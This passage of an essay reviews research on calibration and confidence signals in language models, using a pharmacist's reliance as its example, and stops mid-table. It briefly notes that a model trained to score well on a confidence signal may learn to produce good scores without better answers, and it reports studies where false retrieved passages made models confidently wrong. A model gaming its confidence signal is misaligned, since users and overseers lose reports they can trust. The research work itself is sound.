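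A detector's high score on the original test can come from a cue that will be absent later. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators had marked hallucinations in 86% of the answers in which Llama 2 7B turned structured data into text, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

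A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, an elaborate detector that uses the network's attention, scored between 0.73 and 0.75 overall but only 0.40 within the data-to-text task, which is worse than guessing. A simple probe could identify that task from the hidden states without error, probably because the task's prompts contain data in a distinctive format. A detector trained on the whole collection could therefore learn to recognise the format.

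When the researchers trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on a different set of questions about passages, five methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The detectors also transferred poorly between tasks within RAGTruth, but simple probes had scored only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task, so their scores had little room to fall. The detectors' overall scores were much higher than their scores on any single task.

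### When the model changes

A new model version can change how often answers at a given confidence level are right, even if the questions stay the same. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice questions for the United States medical licensing examination, answers GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right 55% of the time. The newer model was better calibrated here, but a user could not have known that from the probability.

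A probe's weights also apply only to the hidden states of one network. A developer can avoid this limitation by using a second, fixed network to read whatever text the first one generates. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests this design on RAGTruth and reports AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89. The probe was calibrated for the whole collection, in which 34.9% of the answers contained hallucinations. For two of the models that wrote the answers, the rate was near 10%, and the probe's F1 score fell to about 0.40 at the same threshold.

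Bayes' theorem shows what a lower error rate does to a calibrated score. Suppose the scores for good answers keep the same distribution, and so do the scores for bad ones, but the share of bad answers falls from 34.9% to 10%. The odds of an answer being bad before seeing its score fall from 0.54 to 0.11, about a fifth of what they were. An answer with a 50% chance of being bad in the original test now has a chance of

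0.207 / (1 + 0.207) = 0.17

The label exaggerates the danger, so the user checks too much. If an update makes the model worse, the label understates the danger and she checks too little.

A supplier can watch for such changes by continuing to grade a small sample of answers. Suppose answers labelled "95%" were right 95% of the time in May, and the supplier raises an alarm if it finds 11 or more errors in 100 recent ones. This would happen about 1% of the time if accuracy were still 95%, and about 90% of the time if it had fallen to 85%. A fall to 92% would usually go unnoticed, even though it would bring accuracy down to the pharmacist's threshold.

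### When the prompt contains a false passage

Many systems search for documents and put them in the prompt before the model answers. A signal tested without such documents, or with correct ones, may later be used on a prompt that contains a false document. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested how a false document affects a model's uncertainty.

The researchers took questions from two collections that come with supporting passages. For 2,000 questions from one collection and 1,000 from the other, they had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible passages that pointed to a wrong answer. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with a correct one and 15 times with a false one. GPT-4.1 mini graded the replies. The researchers called a question mostly right if more than 60% of its replies were correct,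 and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

Their main measure of uncertainty uses the K largest logits a₁ to a_K for each token:

uncertainty = K / Σₖ (aₖ + 1)

With two logits of 20 and 10, the measure is 2 / (21 + 11), or about 0.063. It treats large logits as evidence, so it falls as they rise. For each reply, the researchers averaged the lowest values among its tokens, so the result describes the tokens where the model was most certain.

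Correct passages moved the share of correct replies towards 100%, and false passages moved it towards zero. Uncertainty fell, as it should, on questions that went from mostly wrong to mostly right. On questions that went from mostly right to mostly wrong, the uncertainty values became more concentrated and generally stayed low or fell further, although they should have risen because the passage contradicted what the model had answered on its own. The effect was strongest in Gemma 3 12B and modest on average in Fanar 1 9B, a model designed mainly for Arabic.

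In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked who the president of the United States was and answered Joe Biden, which was correct when its training data ended. When the prompt stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it answered Oliver Trump, with higher logits than before. When the prompt only instructed it to think about who had won, it replied that it didn't know.

A fall in this measure does not prove that the model gave its answer a higher probability. Adding 5 to both logits in the example above lowers the uncertainty from 0.063 to 0.048 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The average also covers only the most certain tokens, so it could miss an uncertain token in the false name itself. And the researchers looked at questions where the false passage had misled the model, which leaves out any where it only made the model less certain.

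The study then tests whether probes do better than scores taken from the output. The table compares a probe that averages the hidden states of several tokens with the best of three output scores: the average log-probability, P(True), and a score that combines two kinds of logit-based uncertainty. All figures are AUROCs, with the probe's listed first.

| Model | Common misconceptions | Trivia | Maths |
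|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 1 9B | 0.73 and 0.60 | 0.77 and 0.77 | 0.83 and 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 and 0.64 | 0.79 and 0.77 | 0.70 and 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.73 and 0.60 | 0.82 and 0.81 | 0.79 and 0.79 |

The probe helped most on questions about common misconceptions, where a model may well confidently repeat errors from its training text. It added almost nothing on trivia. In these tests the model answered from its own knowledge, without an added passage, so they do not show that a probe would have caught the answer about Oliver Trump. However, Kadavath and colleagues' trained signal did respond appropriately to misleading hints in maths problems, so a trained signal can sometimes detect bad context.

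In a system that searches for documents, high confidence may mean only that the answer agrees with the document. Suppose 3% of the leaflets the pharmacist's system finds are out of date on the point she asks about, and the model always follows them as confidently as it follows current ones. No confidence threshold can then raise the accuracy of the accepted answers above 97%. She needs to know the leaflet's date as well as the confidence score.

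### What post-training does to calibration

Post-training is the tuning that companies give most chat models after their initial training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report for the finding that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

There is a good reason why the original training should produce calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time. Its average loss on them, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true, is

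−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training would probably make such an easy improvement. They extend the argument from single tokens to whole answers, where a model can make the correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. They fully prove one of the argument's three steps and have partial results for the other two.

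The theory predicts that a base model, one without post-training, should be calibrated when it answers in a word or a sentence. It doesn't predict this when the model reasons at length first, because the model may be unable to predict its answer before it reasons. Consistent with the theory, tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters found that only base models that gave short answers were reliably calibrated. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, systematically broke the calibration, and so did step-by-step reasoning.

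Suppose a model correctly estimates that one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. It is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) if it gives the answers at those rates, and 60% of the time if it always gives the first. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the probability that the model gives the first answer towards 100%, while that answer's chance of being right stays at 60%. Agreement among repeated samples rises too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks also reward guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

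*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the damage by comparing the base and tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The study ran the tuned versions both with an ordinary text prompt and in the chat format that users normally see. The table gives averages over the six models, calculated from the study's results for each.

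| Version | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68% | 0.06 |
| Tuned, ordinary prompt | 72% | 0.19 |
| Tuned, chat format | 73% | 0.22 |

Tuning causes most of the increase in error, and the chat format causes a little. The increase varies widely between models. Error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. Asking the models to state their confidence did not remove the difference between base and tuned versions.

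Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. They showed each model the same answer either as its own reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's reply, depending on how they measured it. They suggest presenting the answer as the user's when asking for confidence, which reduced the calibration error for all six models. But they asked about all four options of every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowers confidence will tend to reduce the calibration error on such a set. The improvement may be smaller for the answers that a model chooses, which are mostly right.

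Further training can also repair calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on correct examples, including examples of judging its own answers. Its average calibration error fell to 0.034, compared with 0.135 after more reinforcement learning on the same data. The training covered the same seven tasks as the test, so this result does not show how well calibrated the model would be on new kinds of question. More generally, training a model to score well on a confidence signal can weaken the signal, because the model may learn to produce good scores without giving better answers.

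### When an average hides the case at hand

Suppose nothing has changed since the test. A model answers 1,000 questions, of which 900 are about common drugs and 100 about rare ones. It gets 86% of the common questions and 26% of the rare ones right, for a total of 774 + 26 = 800 right answers. A signal that shows 80% beside every answer is perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 questions, but it overstates accuracy on the rare drugs by 54 percentage points.

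As in the earlier example of established and recent drugs, relying on such a label can improve results on average but worsen them for one group. A hospital that looked only at its overall results would see a benefit and miss the harm to patients who take rare drugs.

The probe in *Grounding Probes* was well calibrated over the whole of RAGTruth, but its calibration error reached 0.121 on individual tasks. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes a method for improving calibration, warns that users should not treat calibrated confidence as a guarantee that an answer is correct.

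Splitting the record into common and rare drugs helps, but the same problem can recur within each group. The pharmacist's next question might involve a rare drug, a child and a dose calculation. The model may have been right on 26% of questions about rare drugs, 70% of those about children and 90% of those about doses, and the test may have included no question that combined all three. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the data do not determine which frequency applies to it.

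*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) illustrates the reference class problem with an American court case. Police arrested Charles Shonubi at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had carried. The estimate for the earlier trips came from data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport during the same period. It could instead have used data on all smugglers at that airport, or on Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and data on toll collectors would have given a very different figure.

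The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, which makes their statistics less reliable. If the model got all four of the test's questions about rare drugs for children right, its true accuracy on such questions could still plausibly be as low as 47%. Wesley Salmon added that the class should be homogeneous, meaning divided by every feature that changes the frequency and by no others. That rules out dividing by the day of the week, but someone must still discover which features matter.

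Reliabilism has a closely related difficulty, called the generality problem. We can describe the process that produced the pharmacist's belief as believing a computer, believing a "95%" label, or believing a "95%" label from this model about a rare drug. Each description has its own rate of true beliefs. A description narrow enough to cover only the belief she forms today has a rate of 100% or 0%, so every true belief would count as justified. The broadest description would make her belief no better justified than believing a random website. A reliabilist who accepts the label because of its record therefore needs something besides reliability to decide which record counts.

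A reasonable choice is the narrowest description that the user could recognise and for which somebody has enough graded cases. The pharmacist can see that a drug is rare, so a record that mixes rare and common drugs should not satisfy her. This standard makes justification depend partly on which tests people have run, which a strict externalist may dislike, but the supplier can use it to decide what to test next.

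### What many predictions make possible

Someone who makes thousands of predictions can do more about the reference class problem than someone who makes one. Multicalibration, which computer scientists introduced in 2018 in work on fairness, requires a signal to match the frequencies in many overlapping groups at once. For every group S on a chosen list,

|average score in S − share of right answers in S| ≤ ε

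where ε is the error that one is willing to accept. A group may also depend on the score itself, such as "questions about children labelled 90%".

A developer can achieve this by repeatedly finding a group where the average score is off by more than ε and shifting the scores in that group by the difference. If the group contains a share m of all questions and the difference is g, the shift lowers the Brier score by m × g². In the example above, the flat signal has a Brier score of 0.16. Lowering the scores for rare drugs from 80% to 26% reduces it by 0.1 × 0.54², or 0.029, and raising the scores for common drugs to 86% reduces it by another 0.003. Correcting one group can make the average score in an overlapping group less accurate. But every correction lowers the overall Brier score, which cannot go below 0, so the procedure must end.

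The same idea settles many disagreements between two signals. Suppose two probes have passed every test so far, but on some large set of questions the first gives each answer a 90% chance of being correct and the second gives it 60%. Whatever the true accuracy is, at least one probe must be off by 15 points or more. Grading a sample of the answers shows which one, and correcting that probe improves it. If someone keeps grading and correcting, the two probes will eventually give nearly the same score on nearly every question.

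Making two fairly accurate signals agree within 5 points on 95% of questions, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 34,000 graded cases. At five minutes each, a pharmacist would need more than 2,800 hours to grade them. For hospital readmissions or insurance claims, the outcomes become known without anyone grading them, so 34,000 cases is a modest number.

None of this establishes whether a signal is right in an individual case. If two signals disagree only about one unusual question, there are no similar questions on which to test them. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. Two signals that both show 80% for every drug agree completely, and any miscalibration on rare drugs will go unnoticed until someone tests those drugs separately. Multicalibration covers only the groups on the list that can be identified from the available information. It also assumes that future questions come from the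 same population as the graded ones, so it doesn't protect against the changes described earlier.

Buchholz is more optimistic about deep networks. In prediction tasks such as classifying images, he treats every feature in the data as a way of dividing cases into narrower classes. An image has thousands of pixels, so a network that uses them all starts from an extremely narrow class. Ordinary statistical methods would then overfit, because there are more features than examples, but large networks can fit their training examples perfectly and still do well on new ones. One proposed explanation is that training favours simple solutions, in which many weights are small or zero. Buchholz concludes that training can keep the features that matter and discard the rest, which would satisfy both Reichenbach and Salmon. He limits the claim to particular settings with very large datasets.

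The argument explains why a network can often predict better than a person choosing among a few classes by hand. It supports confidence signals less directly, because a network can classify accurately and still assign bad probabilities to its answers, as Guo and colleagues found. A small weight also reduces a feature's influence without removing it. Which features matter depends on the data. Prompt format was an excellent predictor of hallucination in RAGTruth, so keeping it as a feature would have been right by Buchholz's standard, but it was useless on other questions.

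### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction instead sets a threshold that limits a particular kind of error. It does not require the scores to be calibrated or the network to perform well. Suppose a supplier wants to accept at most 10% of wrong answers. It collects 99 wrong answers that it did not use to train the signal, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the 90th score. It then accepts only answers that score higher.

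If a new wrong answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only 10 of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of accepting it is at most 10%. This step assumes exchangeability, which means that the graded cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new subject, a false document or a model update can break this assumption.

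Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all wrong answers, so a threshold can accept a larger share of some kinds of error. In the earlier example, there are 126 wrong answers about common drugs and 74 about rare ones. A threshold that accepts 5 of the first and 15 of the second accepts 20 of the 200 wrong answers, exactly 10%, but about 20% of those about rare drugs. A supplier can set a separate threshold for each group if it has enough graded errors in each.

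The guarantee also doesn't give the chance that an accepted answer is right, which, as with Iizuka's filter, depends on the model's overall accuracy as well. If a threshold accepts 10% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones, about 97% of the accepted answers are right when overall accuracy is 80%, but only 71% when it is 26%, as for the rare drugs.

Azizian and colleagues tested conformal prediction where its assumption fails. They trained probes on six sets of questions and tested them on a seventh, aiming to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers. They compared the probe's default threshold with a standard conformal threshold and a more cautious version designed for new tasks. The last column below adds a calculation of the share of accepted answers that would be right, assuming that half of all answers are right and the average rates apply.

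| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, on average | 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, on average | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% | 60% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% | 69% |
| Cautious conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% | 73% |

The standard method met the 30% target on average, but in a fifth of the tests it accepted at least 47% of the wrong answers. The cautious version usually stayed well below the target but rejected three quarters of the right answers. It improved accuracy so little because the probe no longer ranks the answers well, and a threshold only sets a cutoff in that ranking.

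## Where the comparison with human metacognition holds and where it fails

Suppose the pharmacist instead asks a colleague, who says she is fairly sure that sotorasib acts on KRAS G12C. Nobody has graded a thousand of the colleague's answers, but the pharmacist may well rely on her, partly because the pharmacist assumes that people who feel sure have looked into their memory and found the answer there. If networks do something similar, relying on their confidence might be justified in the same way. But research on human metacognition suggests that people's confidence is based less directly on their memory than the pharmacist assumes.

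### How people judge their own answers

The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided thinking into two levels. The object level does the task, such as recalling a drug's target, and the meta level holds a model of how the task is going (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level, and control carries commands back. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the theory applies to memory. A quick feeling of knowing determines whether a person starts to search her memory. Once an answer comes to mind, her confidence in it determines whether she gives it, keeps searching or gives up.

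According to the psychologist Asher Koriat, people infer how likely they are to be right from cues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. This cue is useful because answers that came easily have usually been correct, but it can mislead. If the colleague saw "KRAS G12D" on a conference poster that morning, she might recall it quickly and feel certain of it, even though it is wrong.

Confidence may also depend on how consistently a person would arrive at the same answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that when people choose between two options, how quickly and confidently they answer predicts whether most other people will choose the same option, even when it is wrong. People with the same background knowledge tend to make the same mistakes with confidence. A language model's sampled answers can likewise agree with one another and still be wrong.

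The philosopher Joëlle Proust distinguishes procedural metacognition, in which a feeling guides thinking directly, from analytic metacognition, in which people think about their own thoughts using concepts such as "memory" or "mistake". Procedural metacognition doesn't require language. In one experiment, 20-month-old children selectively asked a caregiver for help when they could not remember where a toy was. Some philosophers attribute such behaviour to simple learning about rewards, and count only explicit judgements of one's own uncertainty as metacognition. On either view, a caregiver can take the child's request as a sign that the child has forgotten.

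Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, proposes that a similar feeling accompanies steps of reasoning. If a card that is green at the top must be red at the bottom, and this card is green at the top, it is easy to conclude that it is red at the bottom. If a card that is blue at the top must be yellow at the bottom, and this card is not yellow at the bottom, then it is not blue at the top. This second step is equally valid, but it comes less easily to most people. Shea suggests that each step produces a "feeling of reliability", which roughly tracks how dependable that pattern of inference is and prompts the thinker to go on or to stop and check. Contradictions, failed expectations and other people's reactions adjust the feeling over time. He argues that the feeling can help to justify a conclusion even for someone who cannot say why the step is valid.

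Shea supports this hypothesis with research on a related feeling, the feeling that a conclusion is right. That feeling can be mistaken. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People tend to give a problem less further thought when their first answer feels right, so they are less likely to reconsider a wrong answer that feels right.

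Sceptics' objection that a network's confidence tracks familiarity or consistency instead of truth also applies to much of human confidence. This objection is a good reason to test a confidence signal, but it doesn't show that the signal is less reliable than a colleague's assurance.

### What people and language models have in common

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) likens Koriat's theory of human confidence to sampling several answers from a model, since both base confidence on consistency. It also reports that people and models both tend to be overconfident, and that when they do the same task, their confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Models translate phrases such as "probably" into percentages much as people do on average, and training can improve the confidence judgements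 of both.

The evidence that models match people at telling right answers from wrong ones is weak. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) notes that some studies even found models better than people, for example at predicting the results of American football games. But these experiments tended to be small, some with fewer than 50 questions. Similar performance would also not show that the underlying processes are alike, because two very different processes can both detect that some questions are hard.

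Liu and colleagues report that models had trouble adjusting their confidence based on how well they had just done, a limitation the same research did not find in people. A person who learns that she got six of ten questions about a new class of drugs wrong will probably be more cautious about the next one. With a fixed model, the supplier has to make that correction.

This difference matters for reliance because it affects how many errors get through and who has to catch them, while other differences affect only whether "metacognition" is the right word.

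### Who reads the signal

The colleague's feeling of confidence arises in her and guides what she does next, whereas a probe's score goes to whoever runs the probe. A probe on its own is not metacognition by Nelson and Narens's definition, because the meta level is outside the system. This does not make the probe less useful to the pharmacist. Steyvers and Peters report that confidence measures computed from token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence a model states, so an outside reading can be more useful than the model's own report.

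Some researchers go further and claim that models can introspect, meaning that they can detect and report their own internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for this. The first is privileged access, which means that the model's report must depend on something in its hidden states that an observer could not recover from the input alone. They write t for the input, h for the hidden states and y for the label that the model has to report, and require the mutual information

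I(t; y) to be low and I(h; y) to be high.

No unaltered network could meet this condition if it is read literally. The input determines the hidden states, so an observer with enough computation could compute from the input anything that can be learned from the hidden states. The condition makes sense if "information" means what a simple classifier can extract.

Singh and colleagues applied it to two well-known kinds of experiment. In one, researchers label sentences according to a measurement of the model's hidden states, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Classifiers that read only the input did as well as the models, whose success earlier studies had taken as evidence that models monitor their own activity. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that the sentences' meaning no longer helped, the models' accuracy fell towards chance.

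In the other kind of experiment, researchers add a pattern representing a concept to a model's hidden states, then ask the model whether it notices an injected "thought". Anthropic's Claude models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues added a case in which they tampered with the prompt instead of the hidden states. Three open models could not reliably tell the two kinds of tampering apart, which suggests that they had detected something odd but not where it was. Singh and colleagues could not test the original Claude model, so its result might have a different explanation.

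Their second condition is a separate second-order process, which takes another of the system's computations as its input. Dependence on hidden states is not enough for introspection, because every output of a network depends on them, including its judgement of whether a film review is positive. Behaviour alone cannot establish that a second-order process exists, so they also want evidence about the mechanism. Steyvers and Peters similarly write that psychologists typically think human confidence rests on a second evaluation of the evidence behind a decision, whereas language models may not form such an evaluation unless prompted.

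The first condition matters in practice because it resembles the earlier comparison of probes with classifiers that read only the question. The second matters to the pharmacist only to the extent that it would help catch errors. A monitor that shares components with the process producing the answer may miss the same false memory, as Teplica and colleagues' experiments suggested. A separate monitor might catch it, but only a test on confident errors would show whether it did.

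Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that even good self-monitoring would fall short of introspection. She criticises what others call the "lightweight account", on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She objects that this account would count many self-regulating systems as introspective when they plainly are not. She also argues that introspection needs a subject who persists through it, whereas each step in a conversation with a language model is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre.

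Zakharova's remaining objection is that a model's reports about itself rest on text that could equally support a claim about another system, so the model could be wrong about which system it is describing. Someone who feels a pain may be wrong about its cause, but not about whose pain it is. In one experiment, a model estimated its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how varied its text is. Zakharova replies that the model may have inferred the setting from what it had written, and another model could presumably have done the same.

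These arguments concern whether a model has self-knowledge. Some philosophers would dispute the standard, because they think people also learn about their own minds by inference. The pharmacist can set the question aside, because she needs the model to be the version the supplier tested, whether or not a subject persists from one token to the next.

### Monitoring without control

Feeling uncertain often makes people think further. Cao and colleagues tested whether it does the same for language models. They gave nine models 100 problems in text, code and images. Before solving each problem, the model rated from 0 to 1 how confident it was that it knew the answer, and was instructed not to calculate anything first. After solving it, the model rated its confidence in the answer. For each rating, the researchers divided the problems into the lowest 30%, middle 40% and highest 30%, and compared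 accuracy and reasoning length across the groups.

Accuracy generally rose with confidence, and the trend was clearer for confidence rated after the answer. Anthropic's models often reasoned for less time when they were confident, while several open models reasoned for longer. Cao and colleagues conclude that the models have usable monitoring but do not reliably use it to control their effort.

The evidence for missing control is weaker than the evidence for monitoring. Only the first rating can test control, since the second comes after the reasoning ends. The top and bottom groups also had only about 30 problems each. Length is an ambiguous measure of control, because a hard problem may need more steps whatever the model's confidence. The result still fits Ackerman's Delegate Game and the steering experiments described earlier, in which confidence influenced some models' decisions but the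 models used it poorly.

Cao and colleagues then supplied the control from outside the model by training a small classifier on the two ratings to determine whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 should stop or try again. For each new attempt, they gave the model its earlier answers and its stated reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning, which might have led it back to the same mistake. A separate step chose among the attempts without access to any confidence ratings.

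On 1,859 benchmark questions, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, and the cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every question and letting a model choose among them cost $1.42 per question and reached only 53.7%. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the confidence ratings. In a test on 100 questions, the full system scored 47.0%, and a version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, scored 45.7%. With so few questions, that gap could easily be due to chance.

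Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on the questions where the model's initial confidence was lowest, and fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, on those where it was highest. A controller that relies on confidence can't do much about confident errors. The confidence ratings also varied far more between problems than between attempts at the same problem (standard deviations of 0.270 and 0.048), so they mostly indicated which problems were hard.

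A model's failure to act on its own confidence signal matters little for reliance when an operator or user can act on the signal instead. It is more dangerous when the model carries out a long task and nobody reads the confidence scores along the way. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that overconfidence leads to poor decisions in such settings.

The operator also needs to know whether a particular model's ratings are good enough to act on. Only one of the nine models, Sonnet 4.6, passed all of Cao and colleagues' tests of discrimination and calibration. The ratings that GPT-OSS gave after answering had an AUROC of 0.87 but a calibration error of 0.41, so an operator would have to recalibrate them before acting on them.

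### Whether the confidence is about this model

When the colleague says she knows about sotorasib, the pharmacist takes her to be describing her own knowledge, not what pharmacists generally know. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether a language model's confidence is likewise specific to that model. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to assess its own capabilities on a particular question, without trying to answer it, beyond what a signal shared with other models would explain.

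Moran and Whiting tested 20 models from seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks: SQuAD (general knowledge), MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), LegalBench (law), SciCode (scientific programming), and MATH and Omni-MATH (mathematics). SQuAD normally supplies a passage that contains the answer. Moran and Whiting removed the passage and asked each model whether it could answer the question without it. They allowed only yes or no as a response. On every benchmark except LegalBench, they also asked models that had succeeded with full information whether those models could have succeeded without the extra help.

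Models answer yes at very different rates, which can hide similarities in how they rank questions by difficulty. Suppose two models rank ten questions in the same order, but one answers yes to the easiest eight and the other only to the easiest three. Their answers differ on five questions, and the ordinary correlation between them is only 0.33. The tetrachoric correlation, which Moran and Whiting used, assumes that a model answers yes when a hidden continuous score passes that model's own threshold. In this example it is 1, because the first model is the one that answers yes in all five disagreements.

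Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis to find how many separate rankings of the questions would explain these correlations. On SQuAD, one factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models largely shared one scale of difficulty and differed mainly in the level of difficulty at which they answered no. The pattern was less clear on MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, where three or four factors mattered. The data from the mathematics and programming benchmarks violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

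The models' performance on SQuAD also had one main factor, which accounted for about 68% of the variation. Each question could therefore be placed on both a shared scale of confidence and a shared scale of performance. The correlation between the two scales was 0.591 across all questions. It fell to 0.230 on contested questions, where between 10% and 90% of the models were right and between 10% and 90% said yes. The variation in one scale explained by the other fell from 35% to 5%.

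These figures describe the 20 models as a group, so they don't measure how well any single model's confidence matches its accuracy. Part of the fall is expected, because removing the easiest and hardest questions leaves less variation, which usually lowers a correlation. The correlation also fell on most of the other benchmarks, but it barely changed on MATH (0.360 to 0.344) when the question about confidence came after a successful answer. The SQuAD result still suggests that the models' shared estimate of difficulty is least informative on questions that some models can answer and others cannot.

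A more direct test compares the models two at a time. If one model says it can answer a question and another says it cannot, the first should be right more often if each has some knowledge of its own abilities. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the order always matches. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge, because a weak model that always says no and a strong model that always says yes would also produce a positive relation. When they compared only models of similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

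MATH was the exception because the reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often worked through it and then reported how that had gone, as Moran and Whiting found when they read the replies. The relation was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where the median τ was 0.129. Pairs of two reasoning models showed no significant relation. Moran and Whiting don't count working through the problem as self-knowledge, because their definition excludes trying the task.

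That exclusion matters less for deciding whether to rely on an answer. A colleague who works out a dose before saying she is sure of it gives the pharmacist better evidence than one who goes by a feeling. The drawback is the extra computation. A system that compares several models' confidence to choose one saves little if each model has to solve the problem first.

The lack of specific self-knowledge matters more to someone choosing between models than to someone reading one model's answer. If confidence mostly reflects a shared sense of difficulty, sending each question to the most confident model will often just select the model that tends to report the highest confidence. Averaging confidence across all the models can help instead. Moran and Whiting took one or two typical models on each benchmark, asked each for its confidence 20 times, and compared those replies with the average of all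 the models' single replies. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC for predicting its success was 0.62 using its own replies and 0.75 using the group average. The group average did better in every case but one, where the two were nearly equal.

The study used yes-or-no verbal judgements, so it doesn't show what a probe could read from hidden states. Its data show that such replies discard information. On three of the six benchmarks, the model's repeated yes-or-no replies predicted success less well than a simple classifier that counted features such as hedging words in the model's reasoning about its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found that trained signals predicted the success of their own model somewhat better than that of another model. A direct test would train probes on several models of similar accuracy and check whether each probe best predicts its own model's results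 on contested questions.

The study also did not include people, whose confidence may be less specific to each person than the comparison assumes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment in which people judged how easy anagrams would be for others. When they had to do two things at once, they could no longer distinguish the anagrams whose solutions they already knew from those that a newcomer would find easy.

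### From one subject to another

Psychologists disagree about how far human metacognition is a single ability. Steyvers and Peters describe evidence that judgements about perception, memory and reasoning share some processes, while other processes may be specific to one kind of task. The evidence on language models is at an earlier stage. Liu and colleagues found early results suggesting that the quality of a model's confidence varies by subject, but found no study of whether one mechanism or several produce that confidence. The steering experiments on Llama-3.3-70B described earlier are some evidence for shared directions in that model.

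Boldness does carry over between benchmarks. The models that answered yes most often on one of Moran and Whiting's benchmarks tended to do so on others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5, and Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. A user could mistake this consistency for dependability, but it doesn't show whether a model answers yes to the right questions.

Differences between subjects affect how far a confidence signal can be relied on, as the probes that failed to transfer showed, but people can partly correct for them. If the colleague feels sure about a child's dose but has only worked with adults, she can discount the feeling because she believes her experience is too limited. Such beliefs can also be wrong, as when a student accepts a stereotype about who is good at mathematics. A probe's score includes no such correction, so the pharmacist depends on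 the supplier's description of what the test covered.

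## What people do when they are shown a confidence signal

Under the decision rule described earlier, the pharmacist compares a calibrated number with her threshold and acts on the result. In practice, she may read "87%" as "probably fine", ignore it, or become warier of every answer on the screen. Experiments with users measure how people respond to the number and whether seeing it improves their decisions.

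### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting outputs that are wrong. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Suppose pharmacists see 100 answers, of which 80 are right, with three different displays:

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
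|---|---|---|---|---|
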